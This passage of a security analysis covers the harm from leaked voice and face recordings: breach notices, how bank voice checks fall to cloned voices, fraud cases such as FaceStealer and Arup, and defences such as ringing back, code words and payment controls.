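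| A vendor analyses callers' emotions | Anonymise, and limit how long the vendor keeps the calls | Some emotion survives, but a strong attacker may identify callers |
| A developer trains a speech recogniser | Anonymise, then check the results for each accent | The words survive better than the accents |
| A researcher publishes interviews | Re-speak from an edited transcript | Nobody can recall the files, so they should contain as little of the speaker as possible |
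| The law requires the original call | Neither; encrypt it and restrict access | An altered recording may not meet the duty |
| A patient banks their voice | Neither | Both would spoil the voice that the patient wants to keep |
| A person publishes a talk or podcast | Perturbation only if it is free and inaudible | It may stop a careless impersonator, but the speaker should assume that others can clone the voice |
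| Many clean recordings of the person are already public | No perturbation | An impersonator can use the older recordings |

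## What to do after recordings leak

Nobody can recall leaked recordings, and the speakers can't change their voices. But the holder of the recordings can make impersonation less likely to succeed by warning the people an impersonator is likely to try to deceive and getting banks to stop accepting the voice as proof of identity. These steps work best before the first fake call, so a quick, incomplete warning is more useful than a thorough one sent three months later.

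### Finding out whose voices leaked

The holder needs to find out whose voices or faces were in the recordings the thief copied, how much clean speech they contained from each person, and what identity data was stored with them. Access logs may show which files were copied. Without logs, it is safest to assume that the thief copied everything the stolen login could open.

Most interviews and many phone calls contain enough speech for a good voice clone, so it isn't worth waiting for an exact count of leaked minutes before notifying people. Those whose recordings leaked with a passport or contact details should be notified before those whose files don't include a name.

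The holder should also search any transcripts for passwords and security answers that people, including its own staff, spoke aloud. Unlike a voice, these are easy to replace. If the recordings have no labels, warning everyone who might be in them is simpler than using software to sort them by speaker. Sorting them this way means computing speaker embeddings, which creates a new set of voiceprints just after a break-in.

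### What Mercor offered

The intruder at Mercor had access until 30 March 2026. Mercor e-mailed its experts in early April about an incident it was investigating, and sent the full notice on 25 June, 87 days after the access ended. Mercor says it needed the time to review the data accurately. That is a fair reason to delay telling people exactly which of their files were taken, but a company can warn people to expect fake calls before it has the final list.

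The notice offers 24 months of free credit monitoring and identity restoration through the credit bureau TransUnion to anyone who enrols by 1 October. The monitoring covers a person's file at that bureau only and sends an alert on the day the file changes. Mercor also explains how to freeze a credit file and advises people to check their account statements. These measures suit someone whose Social Security number leaked. The extortion gang claimed that the stolen files included interview videos. Mercor has never confirmed this, and its notice does not mention cloned voices or fake calls to relatives, employers or banks.

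Credit monitoring detects little of what an impersonator would do with a voice:

| Misuse | Would credit monitoring detect it? | What might detect or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A loan application in the person's name | Usually, if it reaches the monitored bureau | A credit freeze |
| A call to a parent in a cloned voice | No | The parent rings the person back |
| A call to a bank that accepts the voice | No | The bank switches off voice login for that customer |
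| A call asking payroll to redirect a salary | No | Payroll rings the employee on the number in its files |
| A direct debit set up by phone | No | The customer reads their bank statements |

The last of these has apparently happened. National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, has warned that criminals question older people in a fake lifestyle survey, clone their voices and set up direct debits by phone. The warning appears second-hand in a forum thread, *Secure use of voice recognition for access*. Mercor's advice to check statements would help against this fraud, but its credit monitoring would not. The monitoring also ends after two years, and a thief can still clone a voice from the recording ten years later.

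European law comes closer to requiring a useful notice. Under the GDPR, a company must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay and describe the likely consequences. When named voice recordings have leaked, a call in a cloned voice is surely one of these. A fitting notice to an interviewee might read:

> On 28 March a thief copied the video of your job interview of 12 January, in which you speak for about 17 minutes. The thief also copied your passport and your CV, which names two referees. Someone could use these files to imitate your voice and face. Please tell your family, your referees and your employer today that a call that seems to be from you may be fake, and that they should hang up and ring you on the number they already have. Please also ask your bank whether it uses your voice to identify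 you, and if it does, ask it to stop. We will not telephone you about this breach.

The recipient can forward this to a parent without editing it. The final sentence warns them because a thief with the victims' names and phone numbers can call them posing as the company. The company could also offer each person a copy of their own recording, so they know which private details an impersonator might mention, and pay for a new passport. For many people that would be a better use of the money than credit monitoring.

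The organization that held the recordings rarely knows where each person banks, but it can tell banks' fraud departments that recordings labeled with people's names have leaked, without sharing the names. A recruiter knows which employers it sent candidates to and can warn them directly.

### How a bank recognises a voice

To enrol in Voice ID at the Irish bank AIB, customers prove their identity in the usual way and then repeat the phrase "My Voice is my Password". The bank computes a voiceprint and confirms it by text message. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* explains that on later calls, software scores how closely the caller's voice matches the voiceprint, and the bank lets the caller in if the score is above its threshold.

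Schwab, an American brokerage, also uses a fixed phrase. Fidelity, another brokerage, builds the voiceprint from a short conversation and tells customers that nobody can duplicate it or use it elsewhere. That is a bold claim given what researchers have done with stolen voiceprints. According to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*, the bank creates a voiceprint while an agent handles the customer's request, without the customer having to do anything. Customers can choose security questions instead, but some probably don't know that they have a voiceprint. They wouldn't realize that a breach notice telling people to act "if you enrolled in voice recognition" applies to them.

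After a leak, deleting a voiceprint is better than enrolling again with the same voice. New Zealand's tax office deletes a voiceprint whenever the person asks, according to Inland Revenue's *Voice ID*. In October 2026, the Swiss bank PostFinance lost a court case over voiceprints. It needs customers' explicit consent to create them, according to Inside IT's *Postfinance braucht Zustimmung für Stimmabdrücke* (2026).

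### Clones against voice checks

Reporters were the first to show publicly that voice clones could pass a live check. In 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice uploaded five minutes of his own speech to ElevenLabs, made some adjustments and used the resulting clone to get into his Lloyds Bank account, where he could see his balances and recent transactions (Biometric Update, *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*). A Guardian Australia reporter then used four minutes of speech to pass the voice check that protects Australian tax and welfare accounts, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. These two successes show that the attack was possible, but not how often it works.

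Better figures for live systems are scarce, partly because vendors don't let researchers test them. Hwang and colleagues asked two smaller vendors, PicoVoice and Phonexia, for permission and didn't get it, while Azure and Amazon had already restricted access to their services. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites independent audits in which synthetic speech from easily available tools got past voice checks that banks use.

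In a laboratory study, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers (*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). They tested the clones against a speaker-recognition model set to accept only 0.01% of impostors speaking in their own voices.

| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
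|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

Raising the threshold enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also reject many genuine customers, because the team puts the typical similarity between two real recordings of one person at 0.6 to 0.8.

Thieves can also try more than once. If each attempt with a GPT-SoVITS clone has a 56% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

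$$1 - 0.44^3 \approx 0.91.$$

This is probably too high, because a clone that fails once may fail again for the same reason. But a thief with a whole archive can make the next clone from a different recording.

The check that Hong and colleagues describe was a research model trained on celebrity interviews, and they don't mention testing clones over a telephone line. They therefore overstate their results when they call them a failure of commercial systems. A bank's own system could do better or worse.

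Banks can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Chase is developing such a system for incoming calls, according to Mobile ID World's *JPMorgan Chase Enhances Mobile Banking Security with Anti-Deepfake Measures and Passkeys*. The detector that Hong and colleagues trained had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the same three programs. On a small set of clips that included speech from eight newer systems, the rate was 24.84%. Background noise alone raised the 0.83% rate to 16%, though training on noisy speech brought that down to 2.6%.

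HSBC UK's automated phone service handled 450,000 calls a week in 2021. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of genuine callers would flag about 112,000 of them every week. The bank could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more cloned voices.

### What the American guidelines require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for how people prove their identity to federal agencies' computer systems. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Agencies may use faces and fingerprints, but only together with a physical object such as a phone or security key, and they must always offer a non-biometric alternative. The 2025 guidelines were still the latest version in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria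 for latest NIST revision*.

NIST is cautious about biometrics in general because they aren't secrets, and people can often obtain them online or without consent. It also notes that the usual error rate counts only impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a check that accepted one ordinary impostor in 10,000, the most NIST allows for other biometrics, accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program. NIST recommends a limit of 7% for artificial copies.

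Private banks don't have to follow these guidelines, but a bank that still verifies customers by voice alone should be able to explain why it accepts a method that federal agencies may not use.

### Why banks still use voice checks

No large bank seems to have announced by late 2026 that it had dropped voice checks because of cloning, though a bank could have dropped them quietly. Chase and Schwab, two of the six firms that Senator Sherrod Brown questioned about cloned voices in 2023 (Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*), still offer voice checks. The Australian Taxation Office, whose check the Guardian reporter defeated, also still offers them, judging by its *Privacy notice* (2026).

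Some institutions are only now adopting voice login. In *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*, Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, an American credit union, announced that it would introduce voice login at the beginning of 2026, and PLANADVISER reports that more retirement firms have adopted the technology. Microsoft scheduled voice recognition for its call-centre software for September 2026, with one-time passwords and security questions as optional additions (Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026)). Amazon, a supplier, set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for its own service, but a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) blamed poor execution and too little investment, not cloning.

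The banks' best argument for voice login is that security questions, the usual substitute, are weak. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, argues in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that thieves have already stolen the answers to most of them. The US Social Security Administration decided in 2025 that asking callers identifying questions was no longer enough. About 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved a caller changing bank details, according to the agency's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025). After a breach that exposes passports and CVs along with recordings, a bank that goes back to asking for a date of birth may be no safer than before.

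Verification questions also keep out genuine customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander who failed her bank's questions on the phone and lost access to online banking. She said the experience made her feel like a scammer. Newer checks can be just as difficult. In *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore*, O'Connor (2026) argues that multi-step checks have made banking harder for many disabled customers. Voice checks don't suit everyone either, least of all people who are losing their speech.

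Voice checks have probably stopped a lot of fraud. HSBC UK (2021) reported a 50% fall in telephone banking fraud in a year and said it compared new callers with a library of fraudsters' voiceprints. It had identified more than 43,000 fraudulent calls since introducing the system. The bank was promoting its own product, and other changes may have contributed to the fall. It also reported these figures when it could still tell customers that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". The library is of little use against a fraudster using a convincing clone of the customer's voice.

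Still, a check that accepts 56% of clones rejects 44% of them, along with nearly all the fraudsters who don't use cloning. That is a good reason to keep checking for voices that don't match, but not to let a matching voice alone give access to an account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining voice with other checks in response. That seems sensible as long as the same breach is unlikely to expose both the voice recordings and the information used in the other checks.

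Santander has announced telephone banking security that combines the customer's voice with their registered phone number (FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*). Fraudsters can make a call appear to come from another number, so the number helps only if the bank confirms that the call really comes from that line. Codes sent by text message are weak too. NIST classes sending codes over the phone network as a "restricted" method and advises checking first whether the customer's SIM card has recently changed. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, senators wrote that criminals can easily bypass both text codes and approval prompts on a phone.

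A passkey is much stronger. The customer's device keeps a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the bank, which holds only a matching public key. Knowing the customer's voice or date of birth doesn't help a thief, and the passkey won't work on a fake website. Passkeys were designed for logging in online, so for phone calls a bank could ask customers to log in to its app and start the call from there. Customers without a smartphone would need something else, such as a card reader or a visit to a branch.

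The senators list several brokerages that support passkeys but still accept weaker methods. A thief will choose the weakest method available, so adding a passkey to a customer's account after a leak does little to protect it if the bank leaves voice login on.

### Looking for clones in use

Once the warnings are out, the holder and the people affected can watch for misuse. Signs include new direct debits, changed payment details, and relatives or colleagues who mention an odd call. The holder should give people a place to report such calls and keep a list of the reports, since several from people whose recordings were in the same leaked folder would be much better evidence of misuse than a single report.

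Searching for the clones themselves is harder. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tests such a search for voice actors by comparing clones with average speaker embeddings of about 1,100 real actors. The software can miss the right actor or name the wrong one. False matches are hard to avoid with a list this long. If the software wrongly matched only 1% of pairs, comparing one clip with 1,100 actors would produce about 11 false matches.

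A voice actor might accept that, because somebody can listen to the 11 candidates and the clone is probably in a public advertisement. But a clone used in one call to somebody's mother never appears anywhere the software could search.

### Ringing back and code words

In May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro in California and claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and saying she was scared, and then the voice cut off. The man ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. Over five hours, she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter wasn't at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work all day (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*).

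A phone call to a number she already had ended the deception, and would have ended it in the first minute. The fraudster evidently understood this, because he gave orders meant to keep her from talking to anyone else. Advice to ring back only helps if people remember it while somebody is threatening their child. It may help to agree in advance that another relative will make the call, and to practise it once.

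The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Voices Inside My Head* (2024) recommends hanging up and contacting the supposed caller directly, or through other relatives or friends if they don't answer. The number must come from the victim's own contacts, because a number given during the call could be the fraudster's. Calling back can still fail if the fraudster has taken over the person's phone number or messaging account, or if the person is asleep or on a plane.

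Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people, recommends in Arshad's article that families agree on a code word. Cloning software can't supply a word that nobody has recorded, but the family has to handle it carefully:

- They should agree on it in person. A word sent in a family chat is in the archive that a thief might steal.
- The person who receives the request should ask for the word and never offer it. Otherwise a cloned daughter can ask, "What was our word again?"
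- After using the word on a real call they should choose another, in case someone was recording.

A code word would have helped Del Mastro less than it seems. The supposed daughter spoke for only a few seconds, so there was no chance to ask her for it. Her mother could have told the man to get the word from her daughter, but a frightened parent might not take his refusal as proof of a hoax. A real hostage could also forget the word. Failure to give the word is a reason to ring back, but doesn't by itself show that the call is fake.

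The Identity Theft Resource Center also suggests asking questions that only the real person could answer. This works poorly if the leak included years of the person's messages. In 2024 the organisation told ordinary people not to worry much about voice cloning, because it took too much work for criminals to target people one at a time. That reassurance is less convincing now. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that Arshad cites, 12% of the scams reported for 2025 involved AI or a deepfake, although the survey doesn't show how many used a cloned voice.

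No trials seem to compare families who use code words or ring back with families who do neither. The advice rests on cases like Del Mastro's and on the fact that a scammer with a cloned voice can't answer the real person's phone. That evidence is enough to recommend both measures because they are free, but nobody knows how many people manage to follow the advice in a panic.

### Approving payments at work

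In 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected that a request for a secret payment was phishing. The worker then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake, Arshad writes. After the call, the worker put the doubts aside and paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

The worker checked the request, but through a channel the fraudsters had set up. Calling the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory would very likely have exposed the fraud. A rule requiring a second person to approve large payments helps only if that person checks separately, because a second approver on the same video call would have seen the same convincing faces.

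When someone asks to change a supplier's bank details or an employee's salary account, staff should ring the number already on file. A different person should release the first payment to the new account, preferably a day later. In 2025 the Social Security Administration took a stricter approach, which aimed to remove the risk by ending such changes over the phone. This prevents someone using a cloned voice from redirecting a pension by phone, but people who can't use the website have to visit an office.

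Even financial firms can lose large sums to impersonation. In *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (October 2026), McConvey reported that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram. Training staff to be suspicious will not be enough, since the worker at Arup was suspicious and paid anyway. A payment system that won't release money until someone has called back to confirm the request works even when the voice is perfect, provided no executive can waive the rule by phone.

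## How far securing data limits impersonation when cloning models are open

Securing recordings does little to prevent impersonation of executives, officials and broadcasters, because anyone can download a cloning model and recordings of their voices are easy to get. For people with little public audio, it probably does prevent some frauds, even if ringing the caller back defeats a perfect clone. The names, contacts and messages stored with the recordings need protecting whether or not the voice is public.

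### The sceptical case

Nobody can recall an open model, so the copies of Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini that people have already downloaded would still work even if every developer stopped releasing cloning models tomorrow. Preventing clones would then depend almost entirely on data controls, which would have to keep even very short recordings secret. A few seconds of speech are enough to make a usable instant clone, and half a minute gives most instant clones nearly all the likeness they can achieve.

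Criminals may already be cloning voices from such short clips. *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have warned of voice clones of friends and relatives made from five seconds of audio, with losses of up to 4.3 million yuan. The article gives no details of any case, so the five seconds may describe what the software can do rather than how much audio these criminals had.

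CaraComp's *Deepfake Videos and Voicemails* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, lists public social media posts, YouTube videos and voicemail greetings as places where scammers find voices. It names no cases either, but the voicemail greeting shows how hard it is to hide a voice. Anyone who has the number can hear the greeting by ringing when the person doesn't answer, and it often starts with the person's name. If there is no greeting, a fraudster can ring and keep the person talking, as the criminals behind the fake lifestyle survey in Britain apparently did.

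One company's good security may also make little difference to the people in its files, because many other organisations hold their voices too. Suppose 20 organisations have recordings of the same person, and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within five years is

$$1 - 0.98^{20 \times 5} \approx 87\%.$$

If one of the 20 secures its storage perfectly, the figure only falls to 85%. The rates are invented, but the result would be similar for anyone whose data has many holders. For faces, much of the damage has already happened, and better storage can't undo it. In September 2026, the newsletter that published Whittaker (2026), *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, also covered a breach of more than 150 million American and Canadian licence photographs with names attached.

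### What a private collection still adds

Many people have never given a conference talk or posted a video under their own name. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have half a minute of clear public speech that a stranger could find and attribute to them. The share is surely close to 100% for the heads of large listed companies and much lower for retired people. Public clips also don't always identify the speaker. A grandmother may talk for a minute in a birthday video without viewers outside the family knowing who she is.

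Recording people by phone gets round this, but the fraudster has to call each person, and some hang up. The fraudster must then find out whom to deceive with the clone. If it takes an hour to find one person's voice, relatives and phone numbers, 1,000 people take about six months of full-time work, while a thief who steals 1,000 labelled files may get most of this at once. AI agents can now do a lot of the searching, so the thief's advantage is probably shrinking. The advantage matters most for small frauds, because a gang that hopes to steal several million dollars will find it worthwhile to spend days studying one company.

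The knowledge in a private archive is harder for an impersonator to replace. A search engine won't show what two friends discussed in a private chat last week, and a cloning model can't infer it.

### Where impersonators got the voices and faces

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior American officials since April in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The senders built rapport, then suggested moving to another messaging platform and sent a link that gave them access to the recipient's accounts. The FBI later traced the activity back to 2023. It said the impersonators had also posed as White House and cabinet officials and members of Congress, and had contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances.

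The FBI did not say in its warning where the voices came from. Senior officials speak in public as part of their job, so the senders did not need a leaked recording. The private data most useful to them was probably the contact lists in the accounts they took over, which the FBI warned could help them reach more targets.

Two American cases announced a week apart in November 2026 are easy to confuse because both involve a figure of $400 million. One is a prosecution of three men accused of defrauding companies of $129 million with the help of AI, which the US Department of Justice calls "super intelligence" in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that one defendant boasted of having laundered $400 million. The men were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, and the United States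 has requested their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) describes how the calls allegedly worked. A caller imitating the voice or image of a company's chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The caller then referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and gave the payment instructions. The six victims that prosecutors list, among them two hospital systems and a pet food company, lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each.

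Prosecutors have not said what software the men used or how they obtained the voices. Many chief executives give interviews, so public audio is a plausible source. The lawyers' voices hardly needed cloning, because an employee who has never spoken to a lawyer can't tell that the voice is wrong. The defendant who allegedly played most of the British lawyers worked from a handwritten script, which included lines for persuading employees not to discuss the calls with colleagues.

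The other case does involve private recordings. In *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure belonging to a scheme called FaceStealer. North Korean hackers had used the scheme to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) explains how one theft led to the next:

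1. The hackers started with a computer they had already broken into. They copied its owner's contacts and chat histories, took over the owner's messaging account, and secretly recorded the owner through the webcam while they waited for a video call to begin.
2. They wrote to the owner's friends and colleagues from the hijacked account and proposed a meeting. Sometimes they arranged it through Calendly, a genuine scheduling service, as Matthews (2026) notes in *The 6 stages of FaceStealer*.
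3. The link opened an imitation of Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, in which the friend saw the real footage of the owner.
4. The hackers then faked a technical fault and offered a fix that installed malware on the friend's computer. They recorded the friend too, for use in later calls.

The fault probably also explained why the person on the screen did not answer questions. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, adds that the hackers played videos of several earlier victims at once to make the meeting look well attended. They used AI deepfakes only in some instances, to imitate prominent cryptocurrency figures, and otherwise replayed genuine recordings. Removing every cloning model from the internet would therefore have changed little.

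FaceStealer comes closest to a documented fraud built on a private archive. The hackers had all four things an impersonator needs: the person's appearance, a reliable link to a name, knowledge of the person's affairs, and an account that friends were used to hearing from. In several cases they waited months, sometimes more than a year, before emptying a victim's wallets. A company's report of no misuse a few weeks after a break-in may therefore be premature.

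The hackers made these recordings on their victims' own computers, so encrypting a call centre's archive or deleting old job interviews would not have helped. Only the owners of the computers and the employers who manage such machines could have stopped the hackers.

In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail about a fake arrest warrant. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that, according to Sheriff Chris Blackmon, scammers had cloned the voice of his colleague Steve Moser and used his picture. Cole also calls Moser a sheriff, but the local news report she links to is about a sheriff's captain. She does not say where the scammers got his voice, but police officers often appear on local television, and that footage would have been enough to clone it. In similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania, the callers sometimes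 sounded like local officers, but the reports don't mention cloning.

Cole adds that the scammers in the Fideuram fraud cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner. Again, she does not say where they got the audio.

| Fraud | Source of the voice or face | Private data that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated US officials, since 2023 | Not disclosed | Probably contact lists from hijacked accounts |
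| Chief executives and lawyers, 2024–2026 (alleged) | Not disclosed | None reported |
| FaceStealer, 2025–2026 | Secret webcam recordings, some deepfakes | Accounts, contacts and chat histories |
| Florida sheriff's office, 2026 | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Florida woman's daughter, 2025 | Social media videos | None reported |
| Odido, 2026 | No clone | None reported |

Nobody has publicly traced a fraud to a collection of voices or faces that a company or institution leaked. This is weaker evidence for the sceptic's view than it seems, because the source is unknown in half of these cases. The FBI knows where FaceStealer's faces came from because it seized more than 900 of the videos, but in an ordinary telephone fraud nobody recovers the recording used to clone the voice. A trial in the $129 million case may show where those voices came from, if investigators have the defendants'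 computers.

### A theft that needed no clone

In 2026, a hacker broke into Odido, a Dutch phone company, by calling a customer support agent and capturing the agent's login with a phishing page, a fake website that collects passwords. The hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people. Whittaker quotes the security researcher Troy Hunt's summary of the attack as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Dutch police later released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping somebody would recognise it.

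Hackers broke into Google, Cisco and the phone company RingCentral in similar ways. Whittaker, who has interviewed hacking groups, writes that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, though AI may make voice phishing easier for beginners. This makes sense for calls to a support desk, where agents mostly talk to strangers. Sounding like a particular person helps a caller only if the agent knows that person's voice.

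No restriction on recordings or cloning models would have stopped the Odido call. But the call was also how the data got out, because one agent trusted the caller, and a fraudster may now know enough about six million customers to make later calls to them more convincing. Checking callers is therefore part of securing data at a company like Odido.

### A rough estimate

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a fraudster tries once to impersonate each person in a collection of recordings, and let $p$ be the share of those people who also have usable public audio. An attempt succeeds with probability $s_1$ if the fraudster has the leaked data, $s_2$ with a clone made from public audio, and $s_0$ without a clone. If the holder had secured the collection, the fraudster would have used public audio where there was some and managed without a clone elsewhere.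 Securing the data therefore prevents

$$s_1 - \left[p\,s_2 + (1-p)\,s_0\right]$$

successful frauds per attempt.

In an invented example, fraud attempts succeed 10% of the time with the leaked data ($s_1$), 9% with only public audio ($s_2$) and 5% with neither ($s_0$). If 60% of the people have public audio, the success rate without the leak is $0.6 \times 9\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 7.4\%$. Securing the data therefore lowers the success rate by 2.6 percentage points, which prevents 26% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed.

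| People with usable public audio | Success rate with the leak | Success rate without it | Successful frauds prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.4% | 46% |
| 60% | 10% | 7.4% | 26% |
| 95% | 10% | 8.8% | 12% |

With these rates, the share of frauds prevented is always $50\% - 40\% \times p$. It can't exceed 50%, because half of the frauds would have succeeded without a clone. It doesn't fall below 10%, because leaked data is assumed to be slightly more useful than public audio even for people whose voices are public. A thief who has stolen recordings can also use public ones, so $s_1$ should never be lower than $s_2$, and securing data should never increase fraud.

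### What would overturn the estimate

Nobody has measured any of these three success rates. The cloning experiments tested whether listeners thought they were hearing the same speaker, not whether they would send money. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption | Prevented at p = 10% | At p = 60% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 46% | 26% | 12% |
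| Frauds without a clone succeed 9% of the time | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Frauds without a clone succeed 1% of the time | 82% | 42% | 14% |
| The fraudster can record half of the remaining people by phone | 28% | 18% | 11% |
| Half of the people's data has already leaked elsewhere | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Leaked messages and contacts raise the success rate to 20% | 73% | 63% | 56% |

Securing recordings prevents only a tenth of successful frauds when the fraud works nearly as well without a cloned voice, as with the fake lawyers, even if very few people have public audio. When a fraud almost always fails without a clone, for example because the caller must convince a mother that she is talking to her son, securing the recordings of people with no public audio prevents most of the successes.

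The last row is the hardest for the sceptic to answer. If the messages and contacts in a leak double the success rate, security prevents more than half of the frauds even when 95% of the people have public voices. The same is true if the leak instead doubles the number of calls by making targets easier to find. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the information stored with the recordings helps fraudsters. FaceStealer suggests that it can help a lot, but the hackers' success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many of their invitations failed.

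The model also assumes that a fraudster who loses access to the leaked data keeps trying to impersonate the same people. A fraudster who will take anybody's money could switch to people with public audio. Attempts would then succeed 9% of the time instead of 10%, so total fraud would fall by only a tenth. The people in the secured collection would still be better off, and a recruiter can reasonably count that as success, but a government trying to reduce total fraud can't. Switching is less of an option for someone with a particular victim in mind, such as a stalker or a gang that has gained access to one company's payment system.

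### Consent checks at cloning services

Saygili and colleagues describe how Alania-2 checks consent before it makes a fine-tuned clone. The voice's owner must read aloud a random sentence, one of about three million, which expires after 15 minutes, so an impersonator is unlikely to have a recording of the person saying it. A speech recogniser must recognise the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must match that of the uploaded recordings. The service also refuses to generate speech for any sentence it is currently using as a test, because a user could otherwise pass the check by having an instant clone read it.

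The team's error rates for this check are 0.5% for genuine readings and 0.45% for impostors. The first is less reliable because it is based on only 84 pairs of recordings, while the second is based on 2,460 pairs, about 11 of which were errors. A single rejection among the 84 genuine pairs would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be some kind of estimate, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. The check requires a similarity of at least 0.45. In a live test, another speaker's reading scored 0.20, and the service rejected it within three seconds.

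All of these impostors spoke in their own voices. The team reports no test against synthetic speech from another developer's model, and its own instant clones had an average similarity of 0.65 to the real speaker, well above the threshold. The check should stop someone who has a stranger's recordings but no other cloning software. Someone who also has an open model may get past it, but has much less need of the service.

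The bigger gap is that instant clones still require only the user's unverified assurance. An impersonator with a short clip would want an instant clone, so the weaker check applies to the more likely misuse. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add live verification. They also have no special policy for public figures, whose recordings are the easiest to find.

Requiring a live reading can exclude some of the people who need cloning most. Someone with advanced motor neurone disease can't read a sentence aloud in the voice they had ten years ago. Ian Barry might well have failed such a check, because it would have compared his slurred speech in 2025 with an interview from before his illness. A service for patients needs another way to confirm consent, perhaps through a speech therapist who knows the patient.

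Consent checks at hosted services seem most useful against casual misuse, such as by a pupil who wants to make a teacher say something embarrassing or an angry former partner with little technical skill. Even a check that relies on the user's word leaves a record linked to an account, which could help investigators. An organised gang can avoid both the check and the record by downloading an open model.

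### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that a cloning service adds to its audio so that software can recognise the audio as synthetic. Alania-2 doesn't have one yet, though Saygili and colleagues plan to add one. The service labels its output as AI-generated in the headers, the technical information sent with the sound. A fraudster who plays the clip down a phone line sends only the sound, so the person who answers doesn't receive the label.

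A watermark within the sound could in principle carry over a phone call, but the bank or phone company would need software to detect it, possibly different software for each cloning service. Phone lines also discard part of the sound, which may damage a faint pattern. A fraudster using open models can choose one that adds no watermark or remove the step that adds it. The lack of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a voice is real. In most FaceStealer calls, the lack of a watermark would have been misleading because the footage was genuine.

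Watermarks do little for a parent who has already wired money to someone impersonating their child. They are more useful when a cloned recording is public. A voice actor who hears her own voice in an advertisement could ask a cloning service whether its watermark is in the file. A match would identify the service, which may have a record of the customer. A social network could also label watermarked clips automatically.

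### Checks on callers

Verifying a caller's identity works equally well whether the fraudster cloned the voice from a leaked interview, cloned it from a podcast or has no clone at all. The FBI recommends that people call back, agree on code words with family, and confirm a contact's new number or account through one they already trust. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-clone attack by asking the caller a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*.

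The FBI also advises people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and delays in the voice, though it acknowledges that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Looking for such flaws is the weakest part of the advice. The people in FaceStealer's videos had normal hands because the footage was real. Unlike calling the real person, looking for flaws also becomes less useful as the software improves.

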